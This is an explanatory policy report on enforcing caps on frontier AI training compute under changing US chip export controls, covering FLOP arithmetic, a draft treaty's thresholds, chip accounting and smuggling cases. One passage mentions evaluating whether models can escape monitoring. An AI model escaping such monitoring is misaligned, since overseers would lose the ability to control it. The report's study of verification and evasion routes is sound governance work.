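# Whether limits on frontier AI development can be enforced if controls on the spread of AI are loosened

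## What development limits and diffusion controls are, and why one is said to depend on the other

Development limits are rules on what AI systems anyone may build. Diffusion controls are rules on who may obtain the means to build and use those systems, above all specialised chips. International development limits are so far only proposals, while the United States has had diffusion controls in some form since 2022. The two are connected because most plans for checking compliance with a development limit start from knowing where the AI chips are, and many governments ask to buy those chips more freely.

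### Compute caps and red lines

A modern AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. In training, a developer runs huge quantities of text, images or other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Both use computing power, or compute. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for Congress from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes training as often the most compute-intensive part of building a model.

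The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point that the run performs from start to finish. This is an amount, like litres of water, and a chip's speed is the corresponding flow, in FLOP per second. For a run on identical chips:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × share of peak achieved × running time in seconds

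Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that.

A compute cap limits the total computation used in a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The cap is strict, since DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which were near the frontier when the proposal came out, took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

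A red line forbids a capability or an activity at any scale. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would similarly prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence.

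Red lines come closer to what people fear, but they are harder to check. An inspector can in principle add up FLOP, but nobody can determine what a model is capable of by looking inside it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* rates current techniques for examining a model's inner workings as inadequate for proving anything reliably to another party. A cap is therefore often used as an imperfect substitute for a red line. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and that better algorithms and data keep raising what a given amount of FLOP can achieve. For this reason, an earlier proposal for compute limits, *Keep the Future Human* (2023), would let an international agency lower the ceiling over time.

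### Four things that "diffusion" can mean

The word diffusion causes some confusion. USCC defines AI diffusion as large-scale adoption of AI by organisations, which is roughly what an economist would mean by it. When the US Commerce Department issued its "AI diffusion" rule in January 2025, it meant the spread of chips and model weights across borders. Four separate things can spread, and they leave the supplier with very different amounts of control:

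- Chips. Whoever owns AI chips can train or run anything on them, wherever there is power and cooling. After delivery the seller can look in only if the terms of sale, or the law, allow it.
- Rented compute. A customer uses chips in someone else's data centre over a network, often from another country. The customer can train a model without ever touching the hardware, but the data centre's operator knows how many chips the customer occupies and can cut the service off.
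- Model weights. Anyone with a model's weights can copy it, run it and modify it. Some developers publish theirs (an "open" model), and nobody can recall a published file.
- Finished services. The user types a question into an app, or connects software to a model through an API, an interface for exchanging requests and answers. The developer keeps both the weights and the chips, and can log requests or refuse them.

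Access to chips or rented compute matters for a compute cap because it lets the recipient conduct a large training run. Weights and services provide the product of a run that somebody else has already done, so a country could in principle use AI in every hospital and ministry without having the means to break a cap.

### Why enforcers look to compute

Building an advanced model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Data and algorithms are information, and copying them costs almost nothing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons why compute is different. Frontier training requires it, in amounts that have doubled about every six months for a decade. Large data centres are easy to detect. Compute is excludable, meaning that a government can keep it from someone, as it cannot with an idea, because compute is physical. Inspectors can quantify it by counting chips and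 measuring their performance. The industry is also concentrated, with one company making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

The Board adds that excludability, the ability to deny others access, makes compute politically contested, since some states already withhold it from others. A country can use this property to hold back a rival, just as a neutral inspector could use it to enforce a treaty.

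Some stages of the supply chain are much more concentrated than others. The first stage is design, where Nvidia and AMD design chips and pay other companies to make them, and Google designs its own AI chip, the TPU. Nvidia has the strongest position here, partly because its CUDA software has become the standard way to program AI chips. But a design is information, and a new firm can produce one.

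The tightest bottleneck in the chip supply chain is the machines that print circuits onto silicon. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and USCC notes that the Dutch firm ASML is the only company that builds EUV machines. Older deep ultraviolet machines are much more widespread and can make some advanced chips, though less capably. They can't be converted into EUV machines because the light sources and optics are fundamentally different.

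In the next step, fabrication, TSMC in Taiwan turns designs from Nvidia, AMD and others into finished wafers, silicon discs that each carry many chips. The Board's 90% figure refers to TSMC. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Three firms make nearly all of this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging for AI chips.

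After packaging, Dell, Supermicro and many other manufacturers build the chips into servers, which they sell to cloud companies, governments, universities and resellers in dozens of countries. The chokepoints therefore lie earlier in the supply chain, between lithography and packaging. Control over ASML's machines can stop anyone from setting up a second, uncounted source of top-end chips, and control over fabrication and packaging lets an enforcer count the chips before they are widely distributed. Neither control is complete, since Huawei's Ascend chips already offer buyers an alternative to American designs, and a tally kept at TSMC and Nvidia would miss any chips that come from Chinese factories.

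### US diffusion policy since 2022

Today's diffusion controls grew out of rivalry with China, and nobody designed them to verify a development limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, is in charge of them. According to the law firm alert Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS has expanded controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment "in fits and starts" since October 2022 to keep Chinese companies from getting the compute for frontier models.

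For a long time those controls covered hardware but not renting access to it. BIS advised in January 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network did not count as an export. US export controls therefore did not stop a data centre from renting chips to customers in countries where shipping the same chips would have required a licence, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

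The most ambitious diffusion control was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which BIS (2025) published on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Its effective date was 13 January, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. The rule extended chip licensing to the whole world and divided countries into three tiers. Close allies faced few restrictions, while Macau and arms-embargoed countries, including China, faced the tightest. Most of the world was in the middle tier, whose breadth annoyed many governments. IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, from an Indian defence institute, points out that this tier included both Singapore and Yemen.

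Each middle-tier country received a quota of 790 million units of "total processing performance", a BIS measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the quota equals roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents, the figure reported in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. The quota ran through 2027, and a government that reached an agreement with Washington could double it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Companies could go well beyond the quota if they met American security requirements. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the ceiling for a single approved company at 320,000 advanced chips over two years. According to BIS, chips that went to approved companies did not count against the host country's quota.

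The rule also created the first export control on model weights, which applied to certain advanced closed models (those with unpublished weights).

In effect, the rule limited AI development for everyone outside the favoured group. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) quotes the rule's explanation that middle-tier countries could develop "any AI models short of the frontier", and notes that most countries would each have had a fraction of the compute of one leading American company. The White House spoke of "keeping frontier training at home".

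The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) criticised the rule for burdening American companies and reducing dozens of countries to "second-tier status". The rule survived in law for another eighteen months, though accounts often date its end to the announcement. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce had only begun the process of removing it.

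The US then loosened its policy toward China. In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a more capable version of the H100, to China, provided that the sales were licensed and the US government received a 25% cut. BIS formalised a more flexible licensing policy in January 2026.

BIS then tightened its controls again with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule, including its control on weights, but closed part of the rental gap. Morrison Foerster explain that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance, about 760 H100s, to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The rule also requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where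 BIS sees a risk that they will end up in China. BIS (2026) said the aim was to align protections on remote access with the controls on physical shipment.

The thresholds in these rules suit a contest over who leads at the frontier, but they would do little to enforce a cap as low as 10^24 FLOP. A country running its whole quota of 50,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed would perform 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second, by the formula above, and reach 10^24 FLOP in about fourteen hours. A Chinese company renting 750 H100s, just under the November 2026 licensing threshold, would need about 39 days. A quota can therefore keep a country behind the leaders but still leave it able to exceed a strict cap many times a year, unless someone also checks what the chips are used for.

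### The dependence argument

A state with no frontier developer loses little by accepting a strict cap on development, because it has no large training runs to give up, and it would share in the harm if someone else's model went badly wrong. The same state has every reason to want free diffusion, because it can benefit from AI only through imported chips, weights and services.

The argument that these two wishes conflict runs as follows:

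1. A cap on AI development restrains rivals only if each can verify that the others are complying.
2. Verification requires knowing where AI chips are and what their owners are doing with them.
3. That knowledge comes from controlling the supply of chips.
4. Looser diffusion reduces that knowledge.
5. Therefore looser diffusion weakens the cap.

Premise 1 is fairly safe wherever the parties distrust each other. A state could cap its own developers without checking on anyone else, but it would gain little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Premise 2 holds for a compute cap but is weaker for red lines, because research on algorithms may need few chips. For red lines, their proposal relies on interviews and whistleblowers instead.

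Premise 3 is partly true. The proposed treaty relies on the concentrated supply chain to track new chips, and it forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Supply control comes too late for chips already sold, so for those the treaty relies on mandatory reporting, intelligence work, electricity records and short-notice inspections. These methods depend more on cooperation from the country where the chips are than on export licences.

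The fourth premise, that looser diffusion must mean less knowledge, is the most open to doubt. It conflates how many chips a buyer may have with what the buyer must disclose to get them, and an exporter can relax either one. If a government drops its licensing requirement, premise 4 is probably right, because more chips go to more owners in more countries and no one has to say where they went. But a government can also offer more chips in return for more information. The abandoned diffusion rule worked partly this way, since companies earned larger allowances by making verifiable security commitments, as the Carnegie Endowment describes. One provision of the November 2026 rule also does this, by exempting shipments to qualifying American-owned buyers in the five newly restricted countries from the licence requirement if the exporter reports them. *Keep the Future Human* would extend the same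 bargain to states, with export controls on countries that stay outside the agreement and technical support for those that join.

Tight controls can also reduce what an enforcer knows. A buyer who cannot get chips legally may smuggle them, rent them through an intermediary or turn to a Chinese supplier, and the enforcer is likely to learn less from any of these than from a licensed sale. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that the dependence could be reversed, because trusted verification could make it easier to share AI technology around the world.

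None of this justifies unconditional access, and conditional access still raises a practical worry. A chip stays useful for years after the sale, so the buyer's government has to keep admitting inspectors, or passing on their data, long after it has the hardware it wanted.

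## Calculating how many unaccounted chips a compute cap can tolerate

No enforcer will ever know where every AI chip is. Chips break, change hands and go missing in transit, and some owners hide them. A compute cap can tolerate some unaccounted chips, because a training run large enough to exceed it takes many chips working for a long time. Before deciding how strict export licences should be or how many inspectors to hire, it helps to calculate how many chips can go unaccounted for without giving anyone enough to exceed the cap.

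### The inequality

The formula for the size of a training run gives the answer if one reads it from the violator's side. Hidden chips cannot break the cap as long as

N × s × t < C

where:

- N is the number of unaccounted chips that one violator can put to work on the same run. A chip belongs in N if the enforcer doesn't know where it is, and also if it sits in a well-known data centre where nobody checks what it computes.
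- s is the useful speed of one chip, about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for an H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak.
- t is the running time in seconds. The violator chooses it, within the limits of patience and of how long the run can stay secret.
- C is the cap, in total FLOP.

One H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000 H100s, and one of 10^24 FLOP needs about 320. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at roughly $500,000, which makes the cost about $1 billion for the larger set and $10 million for the smaller one. Few organisations besides states and very large companies could assemble the larger set in secret, while thousands could afford the smaller one.

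### Why the draft treaty draws its lines at 10^24 FLOP and 16 chips

Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, have worked out the numbers most fully. They chose a cap of 10^24 FLOP because they expect models below that size to be safe with mid-2025 algorithms, and to leave some margin for better algorithms. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a cap below what already exists, since its limits on warship size made the United States and other powers scrap dozens of large ships.

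A developer planning a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit its training code, its data and an estimate of total FLOP before starting, and American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run in writing. Models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far looked harmless. Monitoring this range is partly meant to help the treaty's technical body track how much more a given amount of compute achieves each year, so that it can adjust the thresholds.

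The draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for a group of chips outside monitored facilities is a compromise between safety and what inspectors can realistically find. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and that one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A limit of 16 is therefore already ambitious, but they say it might have to drop to eight. At 16, the limit spares hobbyists, since very few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips.

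At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second per chip, a legal, unmonitored group of 16 chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. Scher and colleagues assume a faster violator and get 7.3 days and two years. On either estimate, the owner could pass the 10^22 monitoring threshold within weeks but would need years to break the 10^24 cap.

The 16-chip rule works much less well for the draft's other cap, which limits post-training, the further training of a finished model. For models that predate the treaty, the draft forbids more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training. By mid-2025 there were already between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of them with published weights. Nobody can stop people from running the published models, so the draft tries to stop them from making large improvements. But 16 H100s reach 10^23 FLOP in about six months, or in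 73 days on the draft's own assumptions, so the owner of a legal cluster could break this limit without buying more chips.

The rules must also define what counts as one group, because twenty legal groups of 16 chips make 320, enough for a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP if they can work together. The draft counts chips as one group if they share a site, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if their owners network them to work on the same job. It also limits a group's memory to that of 16 H100s, which makes it harder to spread a large model over many small sites. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that these rules will need additions if it becomes possible to train dangerous models across individually permitted clusters. Lowering the permitted size is one option, but it would make tracking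 more difficult and more intrusive.

### How efficiency, number format and run length change the answer

The figure of 320 chips looks precise but depends on guesses about the violator. The table varies them.

| Assumed run | H100s for 10^26 FLOP | H100s for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 40% of peak, 90 days | 32,000 | 320 |
| 16-bit, 30% of peak, 90 days | 43,000 | 430 |
| 16-bit, 40% of peak, 30 days | 96,000 | 960 |
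| 16-bit, 40% of peak, one year | 7,900 | 79 |
| 8-bit, 50% of peak, 90 days | 13,000 | 130 |
| 8-bit, 50% of peak, one year | 3,200 | 32 |

The answer changes thirtyfold between the most and least demanding rows. A cautious enforcer would plan for a competent and patient violator, and so use the lower rows. That may be too pessimistic for an improvised operation, because chips spread over several hidden sites spend more time waiting for data from each other. But it's hard to see how an enforcer could rely on the violator's incompetence.

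Number format matters because chips do arithmetic faster on shorter numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and developers can do much of their training in the shorter format. A treaty therefore has to specify whether an 8-bit operation counts as one operation or as half of one. If it counted as half, a developer could switch to 8-bit arithmetic and fit twice as many operations under the same cap. To prevent this, the draft counts whichever total is higher, the operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent. An 8-bit run then reaches the cap sooner than a 16-bit run on the same chips, so the inequality allows fewer missing chips.

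The number format also affects the chip count. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models on the forum LessWrong, mentions in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, while older chips were twice as fast. An inspector who rated Rubin chips by their 16-bit speed would therefore understate their 8-bit capacity relative to an H100's by a factor of 2.2, and a group of chips that passed as 16 H100-equivalents could do the 8-bit work of 35 H100s. The draft defines an H100-equivalent either by 16-bit speed or by processing performance, which multiplies speed by bit length. The two measures agree for an H100 but can diverge for a chip like Rubin, so a working treaty would have to specify which one applies.

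### What better algorithms do to the count

As algorithms improve, the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Suppose it falls by a factor of g every year. If C is the amount that produces a dangerous model today, then y years from now the enforcer has to keep hidden chips within

N × s × t < C / g^y

Estimates of g have risen over time. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. The draft treaty uses threefold a year, from a 2024 study of language models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed many models and tests on a common scale of capability and estimated roughly sixfold a year.

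Starting from the 32,000 H100s that a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs now, these rates give the following numbers of chips for an equally capable model:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 19,000 | 11,000 | 6,400 | 2,200 |
| 3-fold | 11,000 | 3,600 | 1,200 | 130 |
| 6-fold | 5,400 | 890 | 150 | 4 |

At the sixfold rate, work that requires a billion-dollar cluster would fit within the draft's 16-chip allowance in under five years. Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that FLOP per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with threefold annual algorithmic progress, that cuts the cost of the chips needed from about $1 billion to about $17 million in three years. The paper concludes that to keep detecting the same capability,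 an enforcer has to monitor a growing amount of compute or start with a large amount. It adds that AI systems may automate algorithmic research relatively early, which could speed up the decline in the compute needed.

All of these projections assume that the violator has the improved methods, which is roughly true if developers publish what they learn. If they keep it secret, a violator has to steal or rediscover the methods, and its curve falls more slowly. The draft's restrictions on AI research are meant to slow the fall for everyone.

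Small training runs may also gain less from algorithmic innovations than large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses evidence that many innovations help little, or even hurt, at small scales and only help substantially in big runs. He illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word. In his example, the gain is 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25. If most progress is like this, then rates measured at the frontier overstate how much a hidden cluster can gain, and the last column of the table is the least reliable. This is a fairly direct inference from Davidson's argument, which is about whether AI could rapidly accelerate its own development, not about covert training. It is less reassuring if the concern is runs of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP,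 where such methods may already work well.

Average rates of progress also hide sudden jumps, which give an enforcer less time to adjust than steady progress does. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed 7.2-fold on its own. A similar discovery would reduce the number of chips a violator needs from 32,000 to about 4,500 as soon as the violator learned of it.

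Algorithmic progress also gives a patient violator with a fixed number of chips a reason to avoid very long runs, because a later run with better methods would overtake them. The break-even length is 1/ln(g) years, which is about eleven months at the threefold rate and just under seven at the sixfold rate. The owner of 16 H100s who needs five years to perform 10^24 FLOP could instead wait about a year and a half, train for eleven months with the newer methods, and have an equally good model in about two and a half years. That run would take only about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, well under the draft's cap, but it would still break the treaty unless the owner reported it.

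Much of the draft's safety margin may already be gone. If training efficiency grows threefold a year, each FLOP becomes worth about four times as much over the sixteen months from August 2025 to December 2026, and if it grows sixfold a year, about eleven times as much. A run of 10^24 FLOP could then match one that took between 4 × 10^24 and 11 × 10^24 FLOP when DeepSeek-V3, at 3 × 10^24, was near the frontier. Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem in general terms, and their draft lets the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after thirty days unless the treaty's Executive Council approves it. The United States and China are the council's initial members and each has a veto, so either could keep the cap where it was even as runs below it became dangerous.

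### Whether training compute still tracks capability

According to *The Closing Window*, a training threshold can work only if dangerous models require large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold stay harmless. New evidence on both conditions arrived in December 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed information about its training runs that AI companies usually keep secret.

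In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress and considers training compute an insufficient indicator of capability. As backslashN notes, the post adds that many of the models used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes post-training.

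A cap of 10^26 FLOP would therefore have left most of the year's Claude models legal. That may be acceptable to someone who considers them safe, but 10^26 is too high for anyone who wanted the cap to hold development at or below those models' level.

The same problem arises with much milder rules. When Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law on large AI developers, it called 10^26 FLOP a starting point for regulation. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 because the higher figure can miss capable models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Developers can legally cross these thresholds, but those that do must meet regulatory duties. Setting such a threshold too low creates unnecessary paperwork for some companies, whereas setting a ban too low stops useful work, so treaty negotiators would find it harder to lower their limit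 to 10^25.

backslashN and Nesov disagree about how far the disclosure undermines compute caps. backslashN considers it really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to train dangerous models, if they aren't already. Nesov is more cautious, replying that Kaplan's statement covers most of the released models, so the strongest ones, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, may have used more compute. Nesov supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods discovered in 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of three, in which case repeating it would still take 10^26 FLOP. Those inputs are guesses, and Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so other companies' models may well have needed more. Still, Nesov seems right that the important threshold is the amount of compute at which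 dangerous capabilities appear, and that an efficient model trained with less than that poses no problem for the cap.

If FLOP is a poor measure of capability, a limit could use a different measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies pace themselves by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any post-training. But models with similar loss can differ in capability. According to Kaplan's figures, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for successful answers, can account for gains of this kind. A limit on loss alone would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, and Kaplan worries about the safety of the result. Anthropic would instead combine tests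 of what finished models can do, tests of whether they can escape monitoring, and measures of how much of the development work AI itself performs, with independent evaluators inside the companies.

Such tests would probably measure danger better than a FLOP count does, but they only work if the developer gives evaluators access. An enforcer cannot test a model it does not know exists, so for secret projects it has to rely on physical traces, above all chips. Even if it judged declared projects by their capabilities, it would still need the inequality to estimate how much undeclared development could be happening.

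### Why a lower cap needs tighter accounting

The number of missing chips that an enforcer can tolerate falls in proportion to the cap. If a training run lasts 90 days at 40% of peak speed, the limit is 32,000 H100s for a cap of 10^26 FLOP, 3,200 for 10^25 and 320 for 10^24. Scher and colleagues estimate that an intelligence service could probably find 32,000 chips in one place from the building and its power supply, even without sales records. Finding 3,200 this way is doubtful, and 320 could sit in an ordinary commercial building. Enforcing the lower caps therefore depends much more on knowing who bought each chip and where it went.

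The tolerance is also an absolute number, and this is where looser diffusion has its cost. Scher and colleagues make the point against the idea that an enforcer can ignore chips already sold because new production will soon dwarf them: risk depends on how many chips are unmonitored, whatever their share of the world's stock. One can write

N = total stock × share unaccounted for

so that each doubling of the stock requires halving the share that goes missing. Take a country that bought the 50,000 H100-equivalents that the abandoned American diffusion rule allowed. It could lose track of 64% of them before 32,000 were missing, but of only 0.6% before 320 were. With ten such countries the shares are 6.4% and 0.06%.

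These percentages are somewhat too strict, because missing chips threaten the cap only if enough of them reach the same violator. If 320 universities each lose one H100, nobody can train a large model with them. But an enforcer rarely knows who holds the missing chips, and smugglers who supply a single buyer deliberately concentrate them. An exporter that wanted both a cap of 10^24 FLOP and free sales to those ten countries would have to plan to account for all but about six chips in every ten thousand.

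## Keeping count of chips from factory to data centre

Counting AI chips is a kind of stock-keeping. At any date,

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips whose place and use the enforcer has confirmed

The subtraction is hard because so many chips are sold that even a small percentage error could leave enough for a training cluster unaccounted for. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s, so an inspector who miscounted that quarter's Broadcom TPUs by 1.6% could miss enough chips for such a run.

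### Counting at the factory

Chips are easiest to count at the factory, where few companies hold the records. TSMC knows how many wafers it finished for each customer, and an inspector can compare its records with those of the memory makers and packaging plants. Each model of AI chip uses a fixed number of memory stacks. If the three memory makers deliver many more stacks than the declared chips could use, someone is either stockpiling memory or making undeclared chips.

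Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older method in which employees watched a production run and followed every sealed crate to its destination. This was expensive and open to abuse, and it is hard to do for millions of chips.

A factory can also count its chips correctly but be wrong about who is buying them. In 2025 American authorities were investigating TSMC over its role in making chips for Huawei, which has been on a US trade blacklist since 2019, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. TSMC's production records presumably included those chips, but listed them under another customer's name.

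### Licensing the first sale

An export licence ties a batch of chips to a named buyer, and BIS keeps the file. The public rarely sees these files, but in November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in the export control law to publish some of them. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reports that companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) dates the approvals to December 2025 through May 2026 and lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu among them.

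A licence, however, only gives permission to ship. *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the published entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". The think tank Brookings reports that by mid-May no H200s had been sold to Chinese companies, because Beijing objected to the purchases. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. An enforcer who used approvals as a count would have badly overestimated the number of chips in China.

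The H200 licences are a useful test of looser controls, because BIS let the chips go but attached conditions. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, set them out:

- The exporter must certify that the sale won't materially delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them.
- Total shipments to China may not exceed 50% of equivalent shipments to users in the United States.
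- The exporter must identify and document the downstream users, restrict resale, disclose prospective remote users and prevent unauthorised remote access.
- The chips must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, where the government collects its 25%.

Chips stop at the laboratory because of the tariff, but the stop would also let an enforcer record every chip's serial number before the chips leave. The conditions on users and resale matter more for a compute cap and are much harder to audit. Tang and Tran expect that once chips are imported into a country where American officials have little leverage, they will be easy to redirect, and shell companies will hide who benefits.

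One approval has already raised doubts about the screening. In a New York Times investigation, published in Turkish as *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026) tried to find New Matrix, a Chinese company that the administration had cleared to build H200s into AI computers. Its registered address, in an industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing, was an empty shell with wires hanging where the lights should have been. The company was 17 months old and did not appear in the building's directory. Chinese corporate records linked its owners to Wise Road Capital, a private equity fund that the Commerce Department had itself blacklisted in 2024, as Mills relates.

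Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for companies connected to the fund. 彭 (2026), in *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, notes that this is their inference and that no government has confirmed it. The reports also give no number of chips for New Matrix, according to AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026). The case is therefore evidence of weak screening, but not yet of diversion. It does suggest that some failures at this step are easy to find, since a visit to the address was enough to raise suspicion and a licensing office could have arranged one before approving the company.

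A licence record can also be missing because the seller never applied for a licence. Since November 2023, American rules have required a licence for advanced chips going to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the buyer is a subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia. The diffusion rule of January 2025 moved this requirement to another part of the regulations. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule that May, compliance staff at distributors and assemblers began asking whether the older requirement had lapsed with it, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Over the following year, subsidiaries of Chinese technology companies around Asia obtained advanced chips, in some cases assuming that American controls didn't apply to them.

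On 29 May 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS published guidance confirming that the parent-company test applied. BIS says it has enforced the test continuously since 2023. Bloomberg reported that some administration officials privately disagreed and thought their own policy had left a gap.

Who was right makes little difference to the count. A seller who thinks no licence is needed doesn't file an application, so BIS doesn't learn of the sale unless it asks the seller later. The information was lost entirely because of confusion about who had to report, not because anyone had decided to let these buyers have more chips.

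### Following resale

AI chips often change hands several times after they leave the designer. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that a chip may go through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each transaction is an opportunity for smuggling. Each company in the chain knows its supplier and customer, but no one is required to combine the records. BIS relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' reports of their own violations and inspections abroad. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers, in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that BIS has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after the first export.

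CNAS proposes to fill the gap with a duty to notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. BIS could create this duty under its existing powers. The notifications would in effect form a register of chips, and investigators could follow up on missing entries by questioning any owner who could not name the previous owner, or any seller who could not name the next one.

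Without such a register, investigators have found diversion through mismatches between records that ought to agree. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects the main cases:

- Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's own catalogue of Megaspeed's sites came to about 86,000. A gap like this can have innocent causes, such as equipment in storage, and nobody has proved that the missing 50,000 went to China.
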